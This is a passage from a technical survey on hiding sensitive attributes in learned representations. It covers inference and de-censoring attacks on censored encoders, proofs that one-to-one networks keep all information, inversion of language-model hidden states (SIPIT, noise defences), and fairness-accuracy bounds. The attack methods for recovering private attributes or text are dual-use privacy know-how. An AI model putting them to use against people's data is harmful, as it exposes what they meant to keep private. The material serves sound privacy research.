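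They also did not retest race, the attribute behind the 49.0% and 56.0% figures. The tweets used for race came from a corpus with 2.8 million users, so attackers are much less likely to have succeeded by recognising individual authors. The automatically assigned race labels are unusually easy to predict from the language, but the encoder was supposed to hide them and failed.

Whether transfer matters depends on the attacker. A hospital that knows which of its own patients had chest tubes can train on the same release it wants to attack, so its classifier doesn't have to work on another hospital's scans. An attacker with auxiliary data from a different population needs a classifier that transfers. The relevant test of independence uses new people from the same population. On that test, the leak in Barrett and colleagues' own data was small but present.

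### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov call it "overlearning" when a model learns to recognise attributes that are neither part of its task nor statistically related to it. For their basic inference attack, they use the usual method of training a classifier on the representations of auxiliary data.

For censored representations they added a second attack, which they call de-censoring:

1. The attacker trains a separate model on the auxiliary data to predict the attribute directly from the input. The internal representation of this model contains the attribute in a form that is easy to read.
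2. For each auxiliary example, the attacker computes the censored representation and the separate model's uncensored one.
3. A small network learns to map the first to the second, by minimising the squared distance between them.
4. A classifier learns to predict the attribute from the mapped representation.
5. The attacker applies the mapping and then the classifier to the target's representation.

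By the data processing inequality, mapping a censored representation to an uncensored one cannot add information about the target's attribute. The mapping helps because the uncensored representation gives the network a target for every number in a list, whereas a single label such as "person 212" gives it little guidance on how to transform a long list of numbers. A good enough attacker could reach the same accuracy without the mapping.

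The table shows the attacks' accuracy on encoders censored with adversarial training. The attacker in the fifth and sixth columns had the same architecture as the training adversary.

| Dataset | Task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | Uncensored | Censored | Censored, with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Mortality index | Age band | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% | 32.55% |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% | 59.38% |
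| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% | 40.37% |
| Places365 | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% | 19.71% |
| Twitter | Age | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% | 36.55% |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% | 31.36% |

On FaceScrub, the encoder only had to tell men from women in photographs of 500 people, which it did with 98.8% accuracy before censoring and 97.9% after. Yet its representation identified the person about a third of the time, and censoring barely changed this. The mapping raised identification accuracy by ten points to 40.37% (the published table gives the gain as 12.24 points, which doesn't match the accuracies it lists). The task label cannot explain these results, because knowing someone's gender at most doubles the success rate of a guess about identity, from 1.42% to 2.84%.

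The 40.37% is also higher than the 33.65% for the uncensored encoder, but Song and Shmatikov used only the simpler attack on that encoder. The difference therefore suggests that the simpler attack underestimated the leakage in both cases, not that censoring added information.

Places365 has 365 equally common types of scene in this experiment, so a single random guess should be right 0.27% of the time. The table instead lists 1.37%, which is the rate for five guesses. The accuracies for scenes, and perhaps for identities, may therefore count an answer as correct if the truth is among the attacker's top five, but the comparison with guessing holds either way.

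In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on UTKFace photographs of people of only one race, then applied them to photographs of people of four races. An attacker predicted race from the representations with 62.0% accuracy when the classifier had been trained on only White faces, 62.0% for only Black faces, 60.9% for only Asian faces and 60.8% for only Indian faces, compared with 62.2% when it had been trained on all four. A training adversary could not have prevented the single-race classifiers from revealing race, because it cannot learn to distinguish races from data that contains only one.

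Song and Shmatikov traced the effect to the lower layers. They compared a network trained to recognise gender with one trained to recognise race or identity, and found that the lower layers learned very similar features early in training. General facial features are evidently useful for both tasks. Censoring those layers does work against an attacker who reuses them, but at the strongest setting, censoring the first layer of the FaceScrub model reduced gender accuracy by 45 points.

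Their conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such information is too strong for their own results. On Places365, the non-adversarial method of Moyer and colleagues cut the attackers' scene-recognition accuracy to 2.29%, or 3.10% when they used the mapping, and lowered task accuracy only from 91.4% to 89.8%. Knowing only whether a scene is indoors could raise guessing accuracy to as much as 2.74%, so these attackers recovered little beyond that. Unlike the adversarial method, this one adds noise to the representation.

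### Why a one-to-one network keeps everything

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give a reason to expect deterministic encoders to fail. The previous section mentioned the basic fact that an encoder that can be reversed keeps all the information in its input. Their theorem applies it to networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and passes each resulting number through a one-to-one function, such as the sigmoid or tanh. If the network as a whole is deterministic and one-to-one, then for every layer

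I(S; Z) = I(S; X).

The proof is short. Each value of X corresponds to exactly one value of Z, so the two have the same entropy, H(Z) = H(X). For the same reason the pairs (Z, S) and (X, S) have the same entropy. Mutual information depends only on these quantities:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S) = I(S; X).

This argument works for discrete data. For continuous data, the usual version of entropy changes when a function stretches or squeezes its input, but the data processing inequality gives the same result. Since Z is a function of X, I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X), and since X can be computed back from Z, I(S; X) ≤ I(S; Z), so the two are equal. The same two steps show that the best attacker's advantage is also unchanged (Adv(Z) = Adv(X)).

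The theorem implies that the encoder cannot raise the loss of an unlimited adversary. Any increase in the real adversary's loss during adversarial training must therefore come from that adversary falling further short of the best attacker.

Suppose X equals S, which is either 0 or 1, and the encoder outputs Z = wX for some weight w. At w = 1, the two groups are at 0 and 1. At w = 0.001, they are at 0 and 0.001. An adversary trained on larger values might treat these as the same, but an attacker who multiplies by 1,000 can separate them perfectly. The advantage is 1 for every nonzero w and 0 only when w is exactly zero. Training can therefore keep shrinking w, making S steadily harder for the adversary to detect, without removing any information about S.

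### Where the theorem stops applying

A representation usually has fewer numbers than the input, and a layer that shrinks its input cannot be one-to-one on all real vectors. An encoder that outputs x₁ + x₂ gives 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Cerrato and colleagues write that different inputs always get different representations even when a layer shrinks its input, which isn't true in general. If the input X is continuous, a shrinking layer can remove an attribute S completely. For example, if S depends on only one coordinate of X and the other coordinates are independent of S, the layer can remove S by dropping that coordinate.

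Their claim is nearly right for a finite set of inputs. Changing the encoder to x₁ + 1.1x₂ gives 3.2 and 3.1, which separates the two points. Any given pair of inputs collides only for a thin slice of all possible weights, and removing the attribute requires weights in exactly the right slice. A finite dataset has only finitely many pairs, so an encoder with randomly chosen weights will almost certainly keep every record distinct, however few numbers it outputs.

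The theorem also excludes ReLU, a common neural network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs differ only in how negative they make a neuron, ReLU makes them identical. It can therefore remove information, but not necessarily information about the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, point out that when the data are discrete, the mutual information can take only finitely many values. It stays flat as the weights change, with occasional jumps, so there is usually no slope for gradient descent to follow. When they trained an adversarially censored classifier with ReLU, automated attackers recovered the attribute about equally well at every strength of censoring.

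Computers store numbers with finite precision. The sigmoid approaches 1 without reaching it, but in 32-bit arithmetic its output is exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so inputs of 18 and 25 give the same output. A real network can therefore lose information that the idealised one keeps, but only where its neurons saturate or differences between values are smaller than the rounding error.

An encoder's designer can cause the same loss deliberately by rounding each output to one of a few values. For example, a neuron that outputs only whether its input was positive gives all positive inputs one value and all other inputs another. The theorem also doesn't apply if the encoder adds random noise, because a recipient can no longer work out which input produced a given output. Rounding and noise make it possible for training to remove the attribute, but they don't guarantee that it will. A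 one-bit output might encode exactly which group a person belongs to, and the noise may be too weak to matter.

### Automated attacks on eight methods

To see whether this matters in practice, Cerrato and colleagues built a test system called EvalFRL and applied it to eight methods on six datasets. The datasets were the Adult census data, records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), bank marketing data, German credit records, and two sets of recent census data, one from Alaska and one from Hawaii. The hidden attribute was race or ethnicity, gender, or age, depending on the dataset.

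For each combination, they split the data at random 15 times, and for each split tried 100 settings of the method to find the one that predicted the task best. They then retrained the encoder with 11 weights γ on hiding the attribute, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The loss was (1 − γ) times the task loss plus γ times the loss for revealing the attribute. Finally, they gave each representation to an automated machine learning tool, which searched over model types, settings and ways of preparing the data for the best predictor of the attribute. They trained about 225,000 encoders and other models and ran 110,000 automated attacks.

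Four of the methods either add noise or round their outputs:

- the layer of random bits from Cerrato and colleagues' earlier work
- a version of that layer that rounds without randomness
- Moyer and colleagues' encoder, which adds Gaussian noise
- the variational fair autoencoder, which also adds noise

With enough weight on hiding the attribute, the automated attacker's performance on these fell to about the level of guessing.

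The other four methods were deterministic and had continuous outputs. They were an adversarially trained classifier, a method that penalises differences between the groups' distributions, a reversible network designed to collect the attribute in one number and set that number to zero, and Zemel and colleagues' prototype method, in a software version that returned the same continuous values every time. Against these methods, the attacker performed well above chance at many or all values of γ.

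The two versions of the bit layer differ only in whether the bits are random, and both hid the attribute, so rounding can be enough by itself. The other differences in results are harder to attribute to noise or rounding, since the methods differ in many other ways. The theorem doesn't cover the reversible network, because setting a number to zero is not one-to-one, yet that network still leaked the attribute. At γ = 1 the task drops out of the loss, and the deterministic methods were generally more accurate on the task. Some of the apparent success in hiding the attribute may therefore come from representations that contain less information overall.

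On COMPAS, the adversarially trained classifier made fairly even decisions between ethnic groups, although its representation still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the final stage of the model is weak and makes little use of the representation. A stronger model trained on the same representation would not be limited in this way, so the original classifier's even decisions are not evidence that the attribute is gone.

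### Information that is present and information that is easy to extract

Censoring often lowered attackers' accuracy in the experiments, even though the theorem implies that a one-to-one network keeps all the information about the attribute. Both results can hold because mutual information measures what an attacker with unlimited skill could learn, while real attackers have limited data, time and models.

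Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that takes these limits into account. Let V be the family of models an observer can use. Each model f in V reads Z and assigns a probability to each value of S. Define

H_V(S | Z) = the lowest average of −log f(S | Z) over all f in V,

and let H_V(S) be the same minimum when the models must ignore Z. The usable information is the difference:

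I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, it can be zero even when the mutual information is large. In the previous section's example, two neurons, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, always agree in one group and always differ in the other. The usable information is zero for a linear classifier, because each neuron has the same average in both groups. A network with a hidden layer can compare the neurons, which gives it 1 bit of usable information if the groups are equally common.

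Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In the ordinary sense, the ciphertext contains as much information about its subject as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot break the cipher gets almost nothing. Processing such as decryption can therefore increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it. Song and Shmatikov's mapping from censored to uncensored representations plays a similar role to decryption.

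At best, adversarial training removes the information that models like the adversary can use. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, it removed less than that. The attacker that reached 56.0% belonged to the same model family as the adversary that scored 49.0%, so that family contained a better classifier that the adversary's training had not found.

Making information hard to extract is arguably enough when there is good reason to expect it to stay hard, as with encryption. Modern cryptography is designed to resist every attack that uses a feasible amount of computation, and it rests on problems that many people have tried and failed to solve. A censored encoder, by contrast, has resisted only one small network during one training run. Nothing in its design makes the remaining information hard for others to extract, and the results above show how little extra effort it can take.

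### Do language models map different texts to different states?

Recent work has extended the one-to-one question from small encoders to large language models, whose internal states a device sends to a server in split inference. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Several of the model's components discard information when considered separately, which is one reason to expect that different texts sometimes produce the same state.

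*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the standard design, are almost always injective, meaning that no two different texts produce the same hidden state. The result concerns the last token's hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token, and covers all texts up to some maximum length.

The proof extends the argument about thin slices of weights. For two different texts, the squared distance between their final states is a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights for which the two states differ. Because there are finitely many pairs of texts, the set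 of weights that give any two texts the same final state (a collision) also has no volume, and randomly chosen starting weights avoid it with probability one. They also show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without it, so training does not create collisions either.

Collisions are possible if someone builds them in, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. The proof also assumes exact real numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the training result to a broader class of update rules, but notes that the extension doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates, and that networks with ReLU fall slightly outside the formal argument. Neither proof specifically covers a model trained to censor an attribute, so an adversarial objective would need its own check.

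Experiments have found few signs that finite precision causes collisions, where different texts produce the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, appended every possible token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Storing the weights with only 4 bits produced none either. von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves, which is a more direct way to merge them. In models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families, he found no collisions with 8 bits per number and a small number with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. These searches covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but their results agree with the theory. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*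 (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

If the hidden state Z determines the text X, then Z contains all the information X has about its author. By the argument above, I(S; Z) = I(S; X) for every attribute S, including ones nobody has thought of.

How easily an attacker can recover text from hidden states depends on what else the attacker has. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered texts exactly with SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so the attacker tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. With gradients to guide the search, SIPIT recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds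 each on average. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took over an hour. The method tolerates noise if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates' states. Recovery from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked GPT-2 with a different search, which adjusts a vector freely and looks for the nearest real token only at the end. It recovered 35% of ten-token texts exactly on its fastest setting and 66.9% on its standard one. With twice as many steps as the standard setting and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all the texts and was at least 27 times faster. The hidden states contained the same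 information throughout, but someone who tried only the fastest setting might have concluded that most of the texts were safe.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes a defence that can look good for the same reason. The defence adds Gaussian noise to a hidden state from the middle of the model, and an attacker tries to pick the original text from a list of candidates. Bell first designed the noise to hinder this attacker as much as possible for a given amount of damage to the model's predictions, and concentrated it in 128 directions. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who chose the candidate with the nearest hidden state was right 7% of the time, compared with 93 to 95% for other kinds of noise that did as much damage to the predictions. But an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed, and so gave less weight to the noisy directions, was right every time.

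Bell tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise against this second kind of attacker. None combined moderate privacy with moderate usefulness. One design, which scales the noise separately for each number in the hidden state, kept the attacker's success at or below 0.1% in all 32 combinations of model and layer, but it lost too much usefulness to count as a compromise. The test also measures only whether an attacker can identify the exact text. Noise could make a hundred texts by women indistinguishable from one another and still leave them easy to tell from texts by men.

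## How much accuracy is lost when the attribute and the task are related?

If positive labels are more common in one group than in the other, predictions that are independent of the group must be wrong for some people. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates under such predictions add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels.

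### Deriving the base-rate bound

The recipient computes a prediction Ŷ, either 0 or 1, from the representation Z. For group 1, let

- p₁ be the share of people whose true label is positive
- q₁ be the share whose prediction is positive
- e₁ be the error rate.

Let p₀, q₀ and e₀ be the same quantities for group 0.

Within a group, the true and predicted shares can differ only because of errors. Each false positive pushes the predicted share up and each false negative pushes it down. Some of these cancel out, so the difference is at most the error rate:

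|p₁ − q₁| ≤ e₁ and |p₀ − q₀| ≤ e₀.

By the triangle inequality, going straight from p₁ to p₀ is never longer than going through q₁ and q₀:

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − p₀| ≤ e₁ + |q₁ − q₀| + e₀.

If the predictions are independent of S, then q₁ = q₀ and the middle term disappears, which leaves

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₁ − p₀|.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. The proof assumes nothing about the encoder or classifier, so a better architecture or larger dataset cannot lower this bound.

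In the running example, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so with perfect hiding the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 20%. An encoder with access to everyone's label and group can reach this minimum. It reports the true label for everyone in group 1 and for 400 people in group 0, but reports "positive" for the other 100, whose label is negative. Both groups then have 300 positive reports out of 500, so the group can't be inferred from a report. The error rate is 0% in group 1 and 20% in group 0.

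The encoder could instead change 50 labels in each group, which gives 250 positive reports in both and an error rate of 10% in each. Overall accuracy is 90% either way, and independence doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. If group 0 were 5% of the population, an encoder could put all the errors there, and the overall error rate would be 1% even though a fifth of that group got the wrong label.

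### Allowing some leakage

The middle term |q₁ − q₀| is the advantage of an attacker who simply uses the task prediction as a guess about the group. It cannot exceed the advantage of the best attacker, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − Adv(Z).

Suppose the data holder in the running example accepts an advantage of 0.05. The errors must then sum to at least 0.15, and the encoder can reach this minimum by misreporting 75 people in group 0 instead of 100. Each extra 0.01 of advantage lowers the minimum by 0.01, and at an advantage of 0.2 the encoder can share the true labels.

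The bound applies to the total error, not the extra error that hiding causes. These are equal in the running example because the encoder knows every label, but on real tasks predictors make errors even without hiding. Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data shows how much this matters. They trained a network to predict income, with an adversary that tried to predict sex from its last hidden layer. The base-rate gap is 0.197. The last column below subtracts the difference in positive predictions from this gap to give the smallest sum of errors the theory allows.

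| Adversary's weight λ | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Difference in positive predictions | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

At λ = 5, the adversary had removed most of the difference between men and women, and overall accuracy had fallen by only 0.9 points. The minimum possible sum of errors rose by 0.157, but the actual sum rose by just 0.020, because the network was already making far more errors than the minimum. Raising λ from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed how much the predictions depended on sex. Poor tuning can evidently reduce accuracy more than the trade-off itself does.

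The table measures only what the income predictions reveal about sex. An attacker with access to the hidden layer could have had a larger advantage, so the 0.9-point drop in accuracy came from making the decisions more even, which does not necessarily hide the attribute.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding the attribute brings the two groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar in both groups. The effect was small here, with the difference in error rates staying between 0.106 and 0.116 at every setting.

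### A weaker bound from the Jensen–Shannon divergence

In their work on privacy, Zhao and colleagues derive a different lower bound. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence D between the two groups' label distributions, which is the number of bits the label would reveal about the group if the groups were equal in size. Their bound is

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √Adv(Z))², provided that Adv(Z) ≤ D.

The proof uses the same steps. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality, and within a group, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of that group's error rate.

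In the running example, D is 0.029 bits. With perfect hiding, the formula gives a minimum of 0.0145 for the sum of the errors, while the base-rate bound gives 0.2. At an advantage of 0.05, the formula gives no guarantee because its condition fails (0.05 exceeds 0.029), but the base-rate bound still gives 0.15. On Adult with perfect hiding of sex, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.02 and the base-rate bound gives about 0.20.

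For binary labels, the Jensen–Shannon bound is never better than the base-rate bound. The divergence D is at most the base-rate gap, and (√D − √Adv)² is at most D − Adv whenever Adv ≤ D, so the Jensen–Shannon bound is at most half the base-rate bound. It is much weaker still when the gap is small, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the gap.

### Nine methods compared

Zhao and colleagues also compared nine ways of computing a representation:

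- three adversarial methods: gradient reversal, alternating updates and maximum entropy
- two linear projections that favour directions related to the task over directions related to the attribute
- ordinary training, and principal component analysis, neither of which tries to hide anything
- two methods from differential privacy, one adding noise to the representation and the other to the gradients during training.

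On the Adult dataset, the task was to predict income while hiding sex, education or age (whether the person was over 35). On UTKFace, the task was to tell men from women in photographs while hiding age or race. Each experiment was run ten times.

Ordinary training and principal component analysis hid the attribute least. The three adversarial methods, one of the linear projections and the noisy representations all made it hard to infer. The differential privacy methods tended either to lose a lot of task accuracy or to add too little noise to hide the attribute. This is unsurprising, because that noise isn't aimed at a particular attribute. Noise in the gradients protects the people in the training set, but it doesn't directly limit what a representation reveals about someone who uses the encoder later.

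Zhao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives the best trade-off. The table gives their results for three adversarial methods on Adult at λ = 1, with task accuracy first and the attacker's accuracy second. The base-rate gaps and the accuracy of always guessing the larger group come from their published counts of people.

| Hidden attribute | Base-rate gap | Guessing | Ordinary training | Alternating updates | Gradient reversal | Maximum entropy |
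|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.20 | 67.5% | 85.0 / 74.1% | 84.8 / 66.3% | 84.5 / 66.8% | 84.1 / 69.0% |
| Age | 0.23 | 54.6% | 84.7 / 71.9% | 84.7 / 54.2% | 84.5 / 53.6% | 81.9 / 62.0% |
| Education | 0.17 | 54.6% | 84.9 / 70.9% | 85.0 / 60.4% | 85.2 / 60.2% | 82.5 / 54.8% |

Alternating updates and gradient reversal reduced the attacker's accuracy on age to chance, with almost no loss of task accuracy. This is consistent with the base-rate bound. With age perfectly hidden, the bound requires an overall error of at least 10.6%, since the smaller age group is 45% of the sample and the two groups' base rates differ by 0.233. Ordinary training already exceeded that minimum, with an error of 15.3%.

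The low attacker accuracies are less certain because they appear to come from the adversary used during training, not from a new attacker trained on the finished encoder.

Zhao and colleagues also report that alternating updates, like maximum entropy, lost much more accuracy than gradient reversal at large λ. On Adult, however, with sex hidden and λ = 5, alternating updates kept 84.6% accuracy, slightly more than gradient reversal, so the loss probably occurred on UTKFace. The base-rate gaps on UTKFace are 0.18 for age and 0.04 for race. In principle, an encoder could therefore hide race with very little loss of task accuracy, but hiding age would lose more.

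### When the base rates are equal

If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero. When the encoder can also predict the label perfectly, hiding the attribute loses no accuracy, because the label is independent of the group and the encoder can output it.

Hiding the attribute can reduce accuracy even when the label is equally common in both groups, if the label is easier to predict in one of them. Suppose 40% of each group has a positive label. In group 1 the input determines the label, and in group 0 the input is unrelated to the label. The most accurate classifier labels everyone in group 1 correctly and predicts "negative" for everyone in group 0, so its error rates are 0% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. A positive prediction then reveals that the person is in group 1.

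To make the predictions independent of the group without changing those for group 1, the classifier has to predict "positive" for a random 40% of group 0, which raises its error rate on that group to 48%. No other way of making the predictions independent gives a lower sum of the two groups' error rates, so hiding the attribute raises that sum by 0.08 even though the groups have the same base rate.

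### Hiding the attribute only among people with the same label

The base-rate bound applies when Z must be independent of S. If Z only has to be independent of S given Y, the bound no longer forces errors. An encoder can then share the true label, which lets the recipient predict Y perfectly but still leaks whatever information Y carries about S.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train encoders to match the representation's distribution across groups within each label. They use two adversaries instead of one, the first for people with a positive label and the second for people with a negative label. If both distributions match perfectly, any classifier on the representation has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. The groups' shares of positive predictions then differ by the base-rate gap multiplied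 by the difference between the classifier's true and false positive rates. With a base-rate gap of 0.2, a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would reveal the group with an advantage of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

What the predictions reveal therefore grows in proportion to how useful they are. This makes the conditional target a poor choice for someone who also wants to reduce the label's own leakage. For the base rates in the running example, the two groups' errors add up to one minus the difference between the true and false positive rates. Combining this with the formula for the advantage gives

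e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − Adv(Z)/0.2.

Reducing the advantage to 0.05 would force the errors to sum to at least 0.75, an average of at least 37.5%. Under plain hiding, an encoder with the same advantage needs an average error of 7.5%. That encoder is designed to encode the wrong label more often in one group than in the other, which the conditional target forbids.

In experiments, the method gave a better trade-off than earlier methods on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy.

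### Finding the best possible trade-off

Researchers often plot task accuracy against attacker accuracy. Klein and Nabi, for instance, do this for CIFAR-100 to compare focal entropy with four earlier methods. Such a curve shows what particular encoders achieved, but a better encoder might exist. The base-rate bound doesn't show how much better an encoder could do, because it can be far below any achievable error. That requires knowing the Pareto front, which is the lowest possible error at each level of leakage.

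*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) describes the most accurate classifier under perfect hiding. It ranks the people in each group by their probability of having a positive label and predicts "positive" for the top fraction r of each group. The error is a convex function of r, so standard optimisation can find the best value. The classifier may have to choose at random among people with the same probability.

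The example has two groups of equal size, A and D, and an input that takes two values, x₁ and x₂. Everyone in group A has x₁, and three quarters of them have a positive label. Half of group D has x₁, and half of those people have a positive label. The rest of group D has x₂ and a negative label.

- With no restriction on the predictions, the lowest possible error is 1/4.
- A deterministic classifier can give both groups the same share of positive predictions only by treating everyone alike, for an error of 1/2.
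- A randomised classifier can predict "positive" for a random half of group A and for everyone in group D with x₁, for an error of 3/8.

The base rates are 3/4 and 1/4, so the base-rate bound requires an overall error of at least 1/4. The unrestricted classifier already has an error of 1/4, but hiding the group perfectly raises it to 3/8.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that a representation can match this accuracy while hiding the group from every classifier. For a single known task, the data holder can do this by sharing the randomised prediction itself. Because that prediction is independent of the group, nothing a recipient computes from it can reveal anything about the group. Their proof assumes that the encoder may use the attribute S and that the designer knows the full distribution of the data.

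Privacy also depends on the encoder drawing its randomness only once per person. In the example, someone with x₁ in group A gets a new coin toss each time, while everyone in group D always gets the same prediction. A recipient who sees both "positive" and "negative" for the same person therefore knows that person is in group A.

*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) estimates the front for every level of leakage without training a representation. It measures leakage by the total variation distance, which is the same as the inference advantage. Two results make the problem small enough to solve. First, only the probability of a positive label matters, so people in the same group with the same probability can share a code. Second, each code in an optimal representation needs to include at most one such type of person from each group, because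 splitting a code that mixes more types can keep the leakage the same without increasing the error.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a separate classifier for each group to estimate every person's probability of a positive label, and calibrate it, so that about 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 really have a positive label.
2. Sort the probabilities for each group into a histogram.
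3. Search for the way of assigning people in the two histograms to shared codes that gives the lowest error at the chosen level of leakage.

With perfect hiding, the search reduces to a linear program that pairs people in group 1 with people in group 0. In the running example, 200 people with a positive label in each group share one code, and 200 with a negative label in each group share another. The remaining 200 people, 100 in group 1 with a positive label and 100 in group 0 with a negative label, share a third code. Each code is equally common in both groups. The recipient can only guess the labels of the last 200 people and gets half of them wrong, so the overall error is 10%, which equals the base-rate bound.

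Kozdoba and colleagues computed fronts for three datasets (health, crime and law students) and compared them with fair normalizing flows, a method that trains representations with a guaranteed limit on leakage. The trained representations covered only part of the range and had higher errors than the computed front.

Their solver may stop at a suboptimal solution, in which case the true front would be even lower. Errors in the estimated probabilities also carry over to the front. The method works only for labels with few possible values, so it can't handle many tasks at once.

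Work on fair classifiers also applies to this problem. For a single binary task, the best classifier whose positive rates differ between groups by at most a given amount has the same error as the best representation with that amount of leakage, because the data holder can share the classifier's output as the representation. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) computes how accuracy changes with the allowed difference by using a different threshold for each group.

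To see how the thresholds arise, suppose group 1 gets more positive predictions, and minimise the overall error plus λ times the difference q₁ − q₀. Let π₁ and π₀ be the two groups' shares of the population. The best classifier then predicts "positive" when the probability of a positive label exceeds

½ + λ/(2π₁) in group 1 and ½ − λ/(2π₀) in group 0.

At λ = 0, both thresholds are one half. A larger λ makes a positive prediction harder to get in group 1 and easier in group 0. The paper proves that λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share, so bisection can find the λ for any target. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) describes a classifier whose trade-off between fairness and accuracy users can adjust after training.

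All these calculations need probabilities estimated from a sample. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how close a designer can get to a frontier of this kind with limited data. They find that sampling error affects the groups unequally and work out how many people to sample from each. The choice of usefulness measure also changes the curve. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) considers representations that are exactly independent of the attribute, but measures in bits how much they keep about the task and limits their size.

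### Two harmless labels that reveal the attribute together

The discussion so far has assumed a single known task. Suppose instead that two recipients want to predict different labels, Y₁ and Y₂. The labels are independent fair coin tosses, and S is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree.

Each label is independent of S, so the base-rate gap is zero for both tasks, and a data holder could share either label alone without revealing anything about the attribute. But anyone who has both labels knows S with certainty. Two representations can therefore each pass every test for leakage and still reveal the attribute completely when their recipients combine them.

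A single representation that serves both tasks has the same problem. An attacker can predict both labels from it and check whether they agree. This guess about S is wrong only if exactly one of the predictions is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the two tasks' error rates. Since the groups are equal in size, the best attacker's error rate is (1 − Adv(Z))/2, and so

error on Y₁ + error on Y₂ ≥ (1 − Adv(Z))/2.

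Under perfect hiding, the two error rates must sum to at least 1/2. The data holder can reach this minimum by sharing only Y₁, which leaves the second recipient to guess. The data holder can also reach it by tossing a coin for each person to decide which label to share, and telling the recipients which label it is. Each recipient then gets the label they need half the time and guesses otherwise, for an error rate of 25% on each task.

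*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that a feature's effect on fairness cannot be judged in isolation. In one example, any classifier that uses only one of two features satisfies a fairness criterion, but a classifier that uses both can violate it to the greatest possible extent. Checking each column or released embedding separately is therefore not enough for a data holder.

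### Guarantees for several tasks

Plain independence doesn't refer to any task, so an unforeseen task can suffer a loss of accuracy but cannot make the representation reveal more.

The conditional target is different because it depends on the label. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks on the same population and a representation that allows perfect prediction of both. They prove that the representation can hide S both among people with the same Y₁ and among people with the same Y₂ only if each task has equal base rates in the two groups.

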